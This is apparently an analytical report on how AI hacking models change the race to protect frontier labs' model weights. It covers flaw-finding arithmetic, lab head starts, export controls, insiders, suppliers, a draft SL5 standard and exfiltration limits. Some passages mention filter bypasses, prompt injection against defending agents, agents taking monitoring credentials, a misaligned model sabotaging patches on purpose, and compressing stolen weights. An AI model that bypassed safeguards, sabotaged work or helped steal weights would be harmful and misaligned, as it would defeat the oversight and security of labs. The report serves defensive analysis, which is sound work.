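A published patch shows attackers where to look, even if the program's source code is secret, as ISRG notes. The model leaves this out and assumes that the attacker learns nothing from the fix. Suppose that in the starting case the software's maker takes three weeks to prepare a patch, and the lab takes another week to install it. If publication raises the attacker's rate from 0.1 to 1 per week, the lab's chance falls from 45% to 18%. It would be 49% if the lab installed the patch as soon as it came out, so a week's delay in installing a patch can do more harm than the three weeks spent preparing it.

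It also gives every flaw the same search rates. Schneier's *Simultaneous Discovery of Vulnerabilities* points to a lot of evidence that people do not find flaws at random. Real flaws range from easy to very hard to find. Both sides find the easy ones quickly, so repair time matters most for those. The hard ones may stay hidden until a better model comes out, when everyone who has that model can find them.

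The attacker's rate of 0.1 per week is high by older standards. Lawfare reports that other people rediscovered 19% of the Android flaws in its data within 90 days, a rate of about 0.016 per week. At that rate, the risk during a four-week repair would be only 6%, compared with 33% in the toy model. But the Android figure counts only people who reported what they found, which spies don't do. For the flaws that several groups now report to the Linux developers within days of each other, even 0.1 is much too low.

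Attackers often need several flaws. Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* describes a breach as a choice among many paths, where every step of the chosen path has to work. Suppose the weights sit behind three layers of defense, each with 50 flaws. After the defender's 12-week head start, the attacker has about a 50% chance of finding a usable flaw in any one layer, but only a 12% chance of finding one in all three. Without the head start, each layer would have so many open flaws that the attacker would almost certainly get through all three. Extra layers therefore help most when each layer has few open flaws.

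That calculation holds only if the layers are independent, and real layers overlap. If all three trust the same login system, one flaw in it may open every layer. OpenAI's package service was such a shared weak point in July.

The model also equates finding a flaw with exploiting it. According to CyberScoop, attackers are known to have exploited only 14 of the 1,061 vulnerabilities that researchers credited AI with finding in the first half of 2026, about the same share as for other flaws. But a state that wants a particular lab's weights would examine that lab's flaws much more carefully than a criminal would.

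Finally, engineers keep adding to the original 50 flaws as they write new code, and some of their fixes add new mistakes. A head start helps a lab clear its old flaws, but any flaw it adds after attackers have caught up puts it back in the ordinary race, where its chance of winning was 30% with slow repairs and 55% with fast ones. The lab can avoid most of that race by having its best model check each change before it goes into use.

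### Who expects attackers to gain first

Three groups of researchers that don't sell security products have concluded that AI could help attackers more, at least for a while. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Washington national security think tank CNAS, also recommends more public research money and stricter enforcement of export controls, so CNAS has an interest in governments acting on such warnings.

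CNAS's most original argument is that the cost of running the best models can favor attackers. Older security tools were cheap enough to use everywhere. If a thorough search of one program with a frontier model cost $20,000, a company with 1,000 programs would have to spend $20 million to search them all, while an attacker could search just one for $20,000. This is probably a bigger problem for a hospital than for an AI lab, which owns or rents huge numbers of chips and runs its own models at cost. But even a lab would have to take those chips away from research.

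CNAS also expects AI to carry out whole attacks at machine speed, and the July attack on Hugging Face has since made that look realistic. Its last argument is that AI mistakes matter more to defenders, who may take down their own systems with a bad change, than to reckless attackers, who don't much care what breaks. CNAS says that the decisions of governments and developers can still change who benefits.

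*Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter et al., 2025) reaches a similar conclusion from a survey of research. Guo and colleagues work at American universities and recommend more research of the kind they do, which is a mild conflict of interest. They argue, among other things, that attackers can also use nearly every defensive tool. A program that finds flaws can help either side, and one that installs patches automatically could install malicious software. By itself, this shows only that both sides benefit. The claim that attackers benefit more also depends on their other points, that attackers can tolerate more failures and that fixes take very long to reach users (471 days on average for hospitals).

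Parts of the survey are out of date. Guo and colleagues found no real-world effect of AI on installing fixes and little on writing them, but companies have since used Claude to patch thousands of vulnerabilities. They also left out attacks on cryptography because AI wasn't capable of them at the time, but about a year later Claude found the attack on HAWK. Neither development affects their main conclusion, which depends on how quickly organizations install fixes. That speed has changed much less.

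The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) argues that AI can easily shorten an attacker's work, such as finding flaws and writing exploits, to fewer steps and less time. A defender's work is harder to shorten because it involves checking alerts, coordinating several teams and changing systems that people are using. This argument fits the toy model best. In the model's terms, AI raises a and d a lot but barely reduces L, and the lab's chance falls from 45% toward 30%.

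The National Academies think the advantage could move to defenders over a longer period. Because a defender owns its network, it could run AI continuously on a complete, current picture of it, which an attacker would struggle to get. This assumes that the organization knows what it owns. A family charitable fund paid for the work, so commercial bias is unlikely, but the work is a rapid consultation with no formal findings or recommendations, so it carries less weight than a full National Academies study.

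### Who thinks defenders can keep up

OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman wrote *The Defender's Window* in the weeks after the Hugging Face incident. He agrees that attackers will soon be able to find old flaws in many systems, and argues that defenders have a short time to act first. OpenAI was giving its strongest hacking abilities only to trusted defenders, but open-weight models were a few months behind. Brockman expects defenders to win in the end if they hurry, because models will learn to write far more secure code and to prove that programs are safe.

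Brockman asked a public OpenAI model to check his personal website. It found 13 issues in about 15 minutes and fixed them over the next hour. In the toy model, the attacker's search is almost irrelevant when repairs take an hour. But unlike most of a lab's systems, the site belonged entirely to him, hardly anyone depended on it, and no colleague had to approve the changes.

Brockman also has the most obvious stake in this debate. His advice includes using OpenAI's coding assistant and applying to its program for approved defenders, though he says competitors' tools would also work. OpenAI benefits if readers believe that AI has made attacks much more dangerous and that more AI is the remedy. He may still be right, and the advice to fix things quickly would be sound even if OpenAI sold nothing.

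Other security experts think the alarm is overdone. *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) cites several who believe familiar controls can largely contain the danger. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade, of the security company SentinelOne, complained that people were using cybersecurity as an excuse for "AI doomer arguments". Matt Hartman, a former US cybersecurity official who now works for Merlin Group, listed steps such as monitoring agents, limiting their permissions and detecting unusual behavior. Both men work in the security industry, which sells such controls and so has a reason to say they work.

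Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that a swarm of AI agents might take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called this "not a credible warning" because it did not explain how the swarm would spread, survive or escape the police. Matt Tait, formerly of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, said that a frontier model could not copy itself into the wild because it needs what is effectively a supercomputer.

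Martin and Tait make good points about runaway AI, but a lab also has to worry about theft. A state that steals a model's weights may already have suitable data centers, so Tait's argument doesn't rule out this threat. A spy can also copy one company's files without taking over the internet.

The experts' claim about familiar controls has better support, since OpenAI's own monitors might have caught the July attack if the company had switched them on for those tests. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a carefully designed test network on every attempt, but nobody was monitoring that network, so the result is weak evidence about good design combined with active monitoring.

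Niels Provos, who has run security at Google and Stripe, argues in Resilient Cyber's *You Don't Need a Frontier Model to Find Zero Days* that companies already have more known vulnerabilities than they can handle, so finding more matters less than people think. He thinks experts have understood the real fix for decades, but companies lack the incentive to apply it. Hartman admits that the controls he recommends somewhat reduce capability and speed. A lab racing its competitors therefore has a reason to put them off, even if its model is excellent at finding the lab's own flaws.

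## How long does a lab have its strongest model to itself?

In the toy model of the race to find flaws, a 12-week head start let a lab fix most flaws before attackers could use them. That figure was invented, but published release dates allow a rough estimate of the real head start, at least for Anthropic. It varies a lot with the attacker. A criminal who depends on models that anyone can download has to wait months, while someone who can trick a hosted model's filters may wait only weeks.

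### From first internal use to an open-weight rival

Anthropic's Mythos models have the clearest dates. Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026, after a 24-hour review of whether it was safe to use internally. Selected organizations got it in April. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), in June the company released Mythos 5 to a few trusted partners and Fable 5, the same model with stronger safeguards, to everyone.

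Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI, was the first open-weight model to reach that level in tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). It did about as well as Mythos 5 on three new practice networks with stronger defenses, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Epoch AI considered Mythos 5 only a modest improvement on Mythos Preview in security tests, so Kimi K3.1 Pro has probably caught up with Mythos Preview too.

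| Date in 2026 | Who could use a model of this class | Weeks since February 24 |
|---|---|---|
| February 24 | Anthropic's staff | 0 |
| April 7 | Selected organizations | 6 |
| June 9 | The public, through Fable 5's filters | 15 |
| October 23 | Users of Moonshot's hosted Kimi K3.1 Pro | 34 |
| November 4 (Moonshot's deadline) | Anyone who downloads Kimi's weights | 36 |

Anthropic's staff had the model for about six weeks before any outside organization, and for about eight months before the public could get a comparable one without strong filters. Eight months may overstate the lead, because Moonshot's staff must have had Kimi K3.1 Pro before October 23. The lead may also have been longer, because Kimi matched Mythos 5 on practice networks but may not match it at other tasks. Moonshot says its model is still behind the best closed ones at exploiting software flaws.

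In the toy model, with 50 flaws, the faster search rates and four-week repairs, a six-week head start leaves seven or eight flaws for the attacker to reach in time. With a 15-week head start, the lab has about an 81% chance of closing all 50 flaws, and with 34 weeks it is almost certain to close them all.

OpenAI's head start is harder to estimate because the company doesn't seem to have published when its staff first used each model. It released GPT-5.5 in April, the same month as Mythos Preview, but for general use with filters rather than only to selected organizations. In the summer, the US government asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners at first, according to the German broadcaster DW. By September, when GPT-6 Astra came out, OpenAI was planning to reserve the strongest hacking abilities for trusted testers, much as Anthropic had done in April.

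GPT-5.5 also shows how small a lab's head start over its rivals is. It was about four months of progress behind Mythos Preview on Epoch's index, but within weeks, attackers who wanted a model close to Mythos Preview could try to steal one from a second company. A lab's head start over attackers therefore depends partly on how well its competitors guard their models.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

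Several groups have measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in hacking skill. They match an open-weight model to the closed model that performs most like it, then compare the two release dates.

| Test | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AI Security Institute, short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| AI Security Institute, practice networks | GLM-5.2 | just under 7 months |
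| Epoch AI, combined security index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| AI Security Institute, new practice networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4.5 to 5 months |

The Epoch figure comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and the last row is calculated from the dates above. Through most of 2025, the AI Security Institute had found a longer lag of 6 to 10 months. It trusts its results on short tasks more than those on practice networks because it has many more short tasks. It also thinks its methods slightly underestimate open-weight models because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them.

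These lags are all measured from one public release to another, but a lab's staff have a model before its release. Mythos Preview was in internal use for six weeks before its restricted release. If that is typical, a lab's head start over users of open-weight models is roughly five and a half to eight and a half months.

The lag can also differ by skill. In July, Kimi K3 could sometimes take over a simulated company but wrote no exploits that gave full control. The security firm Irregular reported a similar result in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Kimi K3 kept track of long attacks across several systems and recovered from failures much better than GLM-5.2, but it had no confirmed successes on the firm's harder set of problems.

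Three months later, Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 81% of the tasks on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, compared with 33.3% for Kimi K3, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with much more training on top. A reassuring result for an open-weight model may therefore no longer hold once somebody trains the model further.

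Moonshot had deliberately limited the new model by removing material about cyberattacks from its training data. A version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks, so removing it took away about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. This supports the earlier suspicion that a lab can't remove much hacking skill from a good coding model by filtering its data. Filtering also gains little time when a rival open model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7%, according to Moonshot.

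Meanwhile, the best closed models have improved. Neither Mythos 5 nor Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the hardest range run by the AI Security Institute (AISI). GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra have since completed Zero Energy, which AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes as the hardest so far. The lag has stayed about the same length, but the models available at the end of it are more capable. By late 2026, a lab could expect ordinary criminals to have models roughly as capable as those its own staff had in the spring. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that one successful attack on the new practice networks cost about $42 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which refused nothing.

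### What makes attackers wait longer

Anyone could use Fable 5 from June, but its classifiers were supposed to keep the Mythos-level hacking skills out of reach. Anthropic set them to also block many requests that are probably harmless, so that an attacker who gets slightly past them still gets only harmless help. Anthropic calls this a "safety margin", and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. As a result, the model sometimes refuses programmers' ordinary debugging requests.

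Filters that sometimes fail still make attacks slower and riskier. After researchers found a way around Fable 5's filters, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks that method more than 99% of the time. If the figure were exactly 99% and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. At 99.9%, the chance would be about 10%. But 99 blocked requests would give Anthropic a good reason to look at the account. Anthropic also says that the few answers that get through may lack the detail an attacker needs.

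Filters on closed models may also slow the progress of open-weight models at hacking. According to Epoch AI, open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months in general ability since January 2026, a shorter lag than Barry's figure for hacking. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weakness at writing exploits. A developer who trains a model on Claude's answers can copy Claude's coding skill, but the model learns little about exploits if filters block the answers about them. This is plausible, although Kimi K3.1 Pro's rapid improvement shows that a developer can also teach a model to write exploits through its own training.

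Vetted-access programs, like the one Hugging Face joined after the July attack, replace some of the filtering with checks on the user. OpenAI offers its security partners two versions, Daybreak Blue for general defensive work and Daybreak Red for closely supervised tasks such as simulated attacks. Depending on the work, OpenAI may check partners' identities, log what they do and require them to agree on which systems they will test. Partners can't pass the model on to their customers. These rules make it harder for a criminal to sign up, but a criminal could still use a stolen login.

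Anthropic has gone further and paused the general release of new frontier models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that its misuse classifiers "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic's delay in training its next model is a separate decision. Pausing release keeps a model from customers who would try to get around its filters and from rivals who would distill it, but it doesn't slow a developer that is improving an open-weight model on its own.

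### The export controls of June 2026

The US government briefly put export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5. On June 12, three days after the models' release, it ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals in the United States and abroad from using them. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

Officials acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had got around Fable 5's filters. The researchers had the model identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models. Several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. If that is right, the bypass didn't give anyone a hacking ability unique to Mythos. Anthropic had an obvious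 interest in this conclusion, but it says it reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon, and the government did withdraw the order.

Some American organizations regained access to Mythos 5 on June 26. The government lifted the export restrictions on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had evaluated the risk of the models being diverted to the wrong hands, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

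The order was a poor way to lengthen the head start. It kept attackers away from two hosted models for less than three weeks, but it took Mythos 5 from the approved partners who were using it to find and fix flaws. DW reports that the ban on foreign nationals included Anthropic's own employees, some of whom may have been working on its defenses. Chinese developers could keep training their models throughout, and Kimi K3.1 Pro caught up four months later. An opinion piece summarized in OODA Loop's *Why blocking AI models won’t stop the cyber threats they create* argues that such controls can only be temporary because other companies soon catch up.

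### What ends the head start early

Someone may gain access to a restricted model without stealing its weights. The contractors who obtained an API key in April could use Mythos Preview for about two weeks, when Anthropic had only just offered it to selected organizations. They gained access at most nine or ten weeks after Anthropic's own staff did. In the Hacktron case, skilled researchers used a public model to write an exploit within hours of the model's release, despite its refusals. An attacker who can do either waits much less time than the open-weight lag suggests.

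State hackers are the hardest case. A state could secretly take an open-weight model and train it further on hacking. Moonshot took about three months to go from Kimi K3 to K3.1 Pro, which scored more than twice as high at exploiting flaws. An intelligence agency with enough chips and skilled staff might have done something similar in the same time, and it would have had no reason to leave out hacking data. It could also combine the model with its own zero-days and specialized tools.

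Outsiders can't test these private tools, so nobody can reliably estimate a lab's head start over a capable state. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) mentions reports that suspected Chinese state hackers used autonomous tools against several government organizations in an Asian country by mid-August. These reports suggest that states are using such systems, but they don't show how good the systems are. A lab that wants to stop state hackers should probably treat the published lag as the upper limit of its head start and plan for a much shorter one.

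### If a thief gets the model

Theft would end the head start at once, and might also make the next theft easier. Anthropic wrote in June that Mythos 5 was better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people, which makes it "uniquely attractive to malicious actors". Someone who stole its weights would have that skill without the filters, and could use it to attack other labs or Anthropic's suppliers, or to try to steal Anthropic's next model.

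Suppose an attacker using publicly available tools has a 2% chance each month of stealing a lab's newest model, and that having a stolen model raises this to 6%. Over eight months, the attacker's chance of success would be 39% with the stolen model, compared with 15% without it. These numbers are invented, and there is no public case to check them against. But if one theft makes the next more likely, a lab might reasonably spend more to prevent the first than the value of one model would justify.

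The advantage a thief gets from a stolen model is temporary, because the model becomes outdated. A thief who copied Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic's staff got it would have had about eight months before a similar model was available to anyone. A thief who took Mythos 5 in June would have had less than five months. To keep the advantage, the thief has to steal the successor or improve the stolen model within that time.

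If a lab has already searched its own systems with its model and fixed the flaws it found, a thief who steals the model and runs the same search will mostly turn up flaws the lab has fixed. The two searches won't match completely, because results also depend on how the models' work is organized. The Arizona State team found twice as many flaws in Linux just by organizing that work better. The lab's suppliers may never have had the model at all, so a thief may get more out of attacking them than out of attacking the lab again.

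### Do labs spend the time on their own defenses?

A head start protects a lab only if the lab searches its own systems for flaws and finishes repairing them before the head start ends. Organizations typically take three months to patch flaws that are under attack. At that pace, a lab with a 15-week head start could repair in time only the flaws it found in the first two weeks. With 34 weeks, it could search for about 21.

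There is little public evidence that labs use the time this way. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on its safeguards, but this effort went into preventing customers from misusing the model. Filters on customers' requests don't stop a thief from reaching the weights. Anthropic's count of more than 18,000 internal security fixes is more relevant, but without dates, readers can't tell whether the company made them before or after it released the models that found the flaws.

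The nearest example is in Amodei's November essay, in a passage that Johnson quotes. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had restricted its own staff's use of one frontier model while it did more testing and improved its monitoring and controls. The July attack shows why a lab would want those controls before giving a new model access to its network. But the restriction also limits how much the model can help find the lab's own security flaws, so the lab loses some of its head start while it prepares. A sensible compromise would be to give the model first to a small security team, working in an isolated copy of the most important systems.

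Two incidents suggest that labs don't take full advantage of having their strongest models first. In April, Anthropic had already had one of the world's best hacking models for weeks, but contractors still found a way to get an API key. In July, OpenAI apparently didn't attack its rebuilt package service with its own models before its agents got through it again. These incidents don't show how many other failures the labs prevented, and a lab has good reason to keep quiet about flaws it fixed in time.

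When an open-weight model catches up with one a lab's staff used months earlier, the lab could check how well it used its head start by running the new model against its own systems and counting the serious flaws that are still unfixed. If its own model could have found many of them months earlier, the lab has wasted most of that head start.

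## Which ways into a lab can AI-assisted defense not close?

AI could make a lab's software much safer without making its weights much harder to steal. A lab that uses its head start well can fix most of the flaws in its own software, but an attacker could still bribe an engineer, tamper with a shipment of chips or hide malicious code in a supplier's next update. RAND warned in 2024 that strong security against one category of attack doesn't make up for weakness in another, because each can be a separate path to the weights.

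### Who gains in each category

RAND sorted its 38 attack vectors into nine categories. Its report predates the strongest hacking models, so the judgments below about AI are not RAND's.

| Category of attack | Effect of AI | Reason | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code | Mainly speeds the attacker, until repairs catch up | Models find and exploit flaws faster than organizations fix them | Evidence |
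| Misusing existing credentials | Mainly speeds the attacker | Models write convincing messages and try stolen passwords at scale | Evidence from other companies; inference for labs |
| Undermining the access-control system | Mainly speeds the attacker for now | Models have found weaknesses in cryptography, and replacing it takes months or years | Evidence of weaknesses; inference about who gains |
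| Bypassing the main security system | Mainly helps the defender | A lab can have models check all its settings and look for forgotten copies of the weights | Mostly inference |
| Attacks specific to AI systems | Mainly speeds the attacker | Rivals can train on a model's answers, and AI agents are new targets | Evidence for distillation; inference for the rest |
| Gaining access to data or networks, for example by eavesdropping | Changes little | The attacker usually needs equipment or a person nearby | Inference |
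| Physical intrusion | Changes little | Someone has to get into the building | Inference |
| Attacks through suppliers | Mainly speeds the attacker | A lab can't repair most suppliers' systems itself | Evidence of slow repairs; inference for labs |
| Human intelligence | Speeds the attacker somewhat | AI makes it cheaper to find and approach likely recruits | Inference |

The best evidence for the AI-specific row is a September 2026 warning from the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA. The agencies said six China-based AI firms had run large distillation campaigns against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

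The lower rows rest mostly on inference because hardly anyone has measured them. Researchers have benchmarks for writing exploits but none for recruiting spies. Similarly, RAND's experts broadly agreed about digital attacks but disagreed widely about physical, supplier and human ones.

### Recruited, threatened and planted staff

An employee with permission to open a file doesn't need a software flaw to copy it. RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk.

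RAND also explains why recruiting an insider is easier than people often assume. The recruiter doesn't have to admit to working for a foreign government. They might pose as a transparency campaigner to an engineer who thinks the lab is too secretive, or describe a plan to slow AI down to one who worries about its pace. The recruiter can later use a small favor as material for blackmail. States can also train people to be strong job candidates before choosing which company they will join.

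AI could help a spy agency search public information for lab employees with debts or grievances and keep up friendly conversations with many of them at once. AI can also help the lab by flagging unusual access to files, but spies are rare, so most of the people it flags will be innocent. Suppose five of a lab's 5,000 employees are spies, and a monitoring system flags 90% of spies and 1% of everyone else. It will flag about 50 innocent people and four or five spies. The lab then has to investigate them all without driving away the staff it depends on.

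Colleagues often notice worrying behavior before an employee is caught taking data. RAND cites a US Defense Department finding that people had noticed such behavior before the arrest in almost 40% of cases that ended in a conviction. The figure covers only employees who were caught, so it probably overstates how often people notice those who are not.

The labs seem to accept that they need human expertise against state espionage. OpenAI and Anthropic have been hiring from US intelligence to counter it (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*).

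The two-person rule for access to weights also helps, especially if few people have access. Suppose a state has a 1% chance of recruiting any given one of them. With 50 such people, it has about a 39% chance of recruiting at least one and a 9% chance of recruiting at least two. With 20, its chance of recruiting at least two falls below 2%. Some of RAND's experts insisted that a lab must cut the number to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. AI might make the cut easier if models can do more of the work that now requires people to handle weights directly.

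### Impersonating colleagues

To deceive a particular employee, an attacker used to have to spend time learning who the target worked with, imitating one of those people and keeping the conversation going. RAND noted in 2024 that language models were already automating this work. Deceiving employees was never very hard, though. According to RAND, Lapsus$, a loose group that included teenagers, used targeted deception and other tricks to get into Microsoft, Nvidia and Samsung.

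Low cost matters because an attacker needs only one success. If each tailored message has a 0.5% chance of working, 1,000 of them have a 99% chance of fooling at least one person. Training staff might halve the success rate, but the attacker would still have a 92% chance.

A better defense is to make the deception useless. A hardware security key is a small device that checks which website is requesting a login before approving it, so an employee who falls for a fake login page can't give away a working password. The key doesn't help if a caller persuades the help desk to register a new one or asks a colleague to change a setting. For those requests, the lab needs a rule that staff confirm through a separate channel, even if they recognize the voice. AI can remind staff of the rule, but the rule protects the lab only if they follow it.

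### Buildings and chips

RAND lists cases in which intruders walked in. At a London bank, attackers posing as overnight cleaners planted devices that recorded what staff typed.

An air gap, which disconnects a network from the outside world, removes the easiest digital routes into it but not all of them. RAND cites a count of 17 malware families, found over 15 years, that used USB devices to reach air-gapped networks. Investigators suspected that states were behind all 17. One expert told RAND that automatic tests on classified networks found about 300 unintended connections a year. AI can help watch cameras and logs, but protecting these networks depends mostly on guards, locked doors and device searches.

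Tampered hardware is harder to deal with because a patch can't remove a malicious circuit. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, warn that someone who alters a chip during manufacturing could bypass every other security mechanism. They recommend inspecting important components with X-rays and electrical tests, but inspecting a sample may not be enough. If a lab receives 10,000 chips, ten of them altered, and inspects 500 at random, it has only a 40% chance of examining an altered chip, and it must then recognize the alteration.

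### Suppliers inside the lab

A lab that installs updates quickly closes known flaws sooner, but it also brings in a malicious update sooner if an attacker has broken into the supplier. In the SolarWinds attack, intruders went through a software supplier to reach Microsoft, Intel, Cisco and several US government departments. Attackers later broke into the login provider Okta through one of its contractors, which gave them a route to 366 companies.

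Labs depend heavily on free software that outsiders maintain. *Attackers are targeting open-source AI just as Big Tech is embracing it* (Tucker, 2026) quotes security professionals who expect to be finding and patching holes "forever". A lab can have a model read each update before installing it, which should catch crude tampering. The lab can't check updates this way for a service that runs on the supplier's computers, such as a chat system.

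The safest approach is to keep suppliers away from the weights. For SL5, the level meant to stop the most capable states, RAND calls for all software to come from the lab itself or from an extremely reliable source. A few years ago, that would have been far too expensive for most companies. AI may make it practical for a small protected system by rewriting the few outside components the system needs, and this may be the largest contribution AI can make against supplier attacks.

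### How a state combines them

RAND found eight attack vectors that are probably out of reach for criminals but feasible for states. A state can also use a different vector for each step of an operation.

Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's nuclear program, is the classic example of an attack that combined several ways in. It used at least four zero-days and, according to news reports that RAND cites, also involved front companies, attacks on five suppliers and a mechanic who carried a USB device into the plant. Software patching and physical searches address different parts of such an attack, and better patching would not have stopped the mechanic. Brundage's *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* mentions a reported cost of about a billion dollars, which matches the budget of RAND's strongest class of attacker.

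A state could attack the two-person rule in a similar way, by bribing one engineer and taking over another's account. It may also have a larger stock of zero-days, which are flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about. RAND says Chinese law requires people to report zero-days to the government before they tell the maker. Extra layers of software protection can stop an attacker who has two zero-days, but are much less useful against one who has 50.

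AI probably also makes insiders more valuable to attackers. A recruit once needed the skill to get from their own account to the model weights. Now a junior employee could provide the initial access and let AI agents find the rest of the way. OpenAI's agents took a similar path in July 2026, but nobody has publicly documented a spy using agents this way, so the claim about insiders is still an inference.

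### When the defender is an AI model

A lab that relies on AI for defense gives attackers another target. An agent that reviews code or answers security alerts has to read text from outside the lab, and attackers may have written some of that text to mislead it.

According to Educated Guesswork, a security website, anyone who can supply a model's input can deliberately make it misbehave, and nobody knows how to remove this risk entirely. RAND lists cases in which researchers got AI applications to run code that the applications should have refused. Thiergart and colleagues warn about outside data written to fool AI systems that review or harden code. They want labs to hold all outside data in a separate area and screen it before those systems read it, but they admit that the best available screening can't stop sophisticated attackers. People would review only what the screening flags, so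 text that fools it may reach the AI systems without anyone reading it.

An intruder could also take over the defending agent's account. The more systems the agent can inspect and repair, the more an intruder gains from controlling it. In July, OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for the company's security monitoring tool.

Finally, the agent may do poor work that looks fine, like some of the AI-written patches that Mierczuk and colleagues tested. A misaligned model might do this on purpose. Thiergart and colleagues treat such a model as a kind of insider threat, but their first draft has no measures aimed specifically at it.

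Having a second copy of the model check the first helps less than having a second person. If each reviewer has an independent 1% chance of approving a malicious change, the chance that both approve it is one in 10,000. But two copies of the same model may be fooled by the same text, which would keep the chance near one in 100. A lab would do better to use a different model or a person as the second reviewer. It can also prevent any agent that reads outside text from changing anything important.

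### A draft standard for SL5

Thiergart and colleagues published their draft in March 2026 for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort that includes security staff from frontier labs. They assume an attacker in RAND's strongest class, whose methods are years ahead of public knowledge.

The draft is mainly meant for a lab close to fully automating AI research. Such a lab would get more value from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, so it could accept cutting that model off from the internet. The draft's main requirements are as follows.

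| Area | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Network | No connection to outside networks, with the weights in smaller sealed zones called weight enclaves |
| Code | Only tested and cryptographically signed programs run in an enclave |
| Exits | Hardware limits how much data can leave an enclave |
| People | Five levels of vetting, and two authorized people for sensitive operations |
| Buildings | Controlled double doors, no wireless devices, and shielding against leaked radio signals |
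| Chips | AI chips keep their data from the computer that hosts them and resist physical tampering |
| Suppliers | Inspection of components and screening of all outside data |

These measures still help when the software has flaws. Suppose a server in an enclave has a flaw that only a foreign intelligence agency knows about. The agency can't reach the server over the internet, so it needs a person, a device or a piece of data to carry the attack inside. The chips run only signed code, so the agency must also steal a signing key or misuse an approved program. If it gets that far, the enclave's limited outbound bandwidth slows the theft of the weights. Copying the weights to a disk and carrying it out would be faster, but two people have to approve the copy.

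A lab can't cut off a public chatbot in this way. For hosted models, RAND suggests sealed hardware that can answer questions but can't output the weights, though it knew of no existing version. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, also recommends work on hardware protection for weights.

### The arithmetic of a narrow exit

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) gives the basic reasoning behind limits on outgoing data. If only 10 gigabytes leave a data center, nobody can have stolen more than that over its network, so the lab can limit how much is stolen without predicting how an attack will work.

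Consider a model whose weights take up 12 terabytes. As an example for SL4, the level below SL5, RAND suggests limiting outgoing data to 5% of the weights' size per year, which is 600 gigabytes for this model, or 50 gigabytes a month. RAND gives the same monthly figure as a limit for an isolated network at SL5. The time a thief needs is

time = file size / (compression × monthly limit).

A thief can shorten the transfer by compressing the weights first. Companies compress models to run them cheaply, which makes the weights up to four times smaller. A thief can compress them further, because more training after the theft can repair much of the damage to the model. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this allows compression of 16 to 100 times. The last column below assumes that the lab has a 1% chance of noticing the theft each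 day.

| Compression | Data to send | Time needed | Chance the lab never notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 TB | 20 years | Almost zero |
| 4 times | 3 TB | 5 years | Almost zero |
| 16 times | 750 GB | 15 months | 1% |
| 100 times | 120 GB | 2.4 months | 48% |

Brown and colleagues have good evidence for the lower estimate, at least for small models. They compressed a model with 1.5 billion parameters about 16 times, retrained it on a tiny fraction of its original data, and lost only 1.6% of its accuracy on a broad knowledge test. The estimate of 100 times depends partly on how closely compressed weights matched the originals in a larger model, and a close match doesn't prove that a stolen copy would work well. But larger models seemed easier to compress, so a lab can't assume that its own models are safe.

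The table also assumes that the thief can use all the outbound capacity. If the thief can hide only a tenth as much data in legitimate traffic, even the 100-fold case takes two years. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends another obstacle, letting a message leave only if it answers a request from outside. A thief would then need accounts that send requests, and the lab could investigate those accounts.

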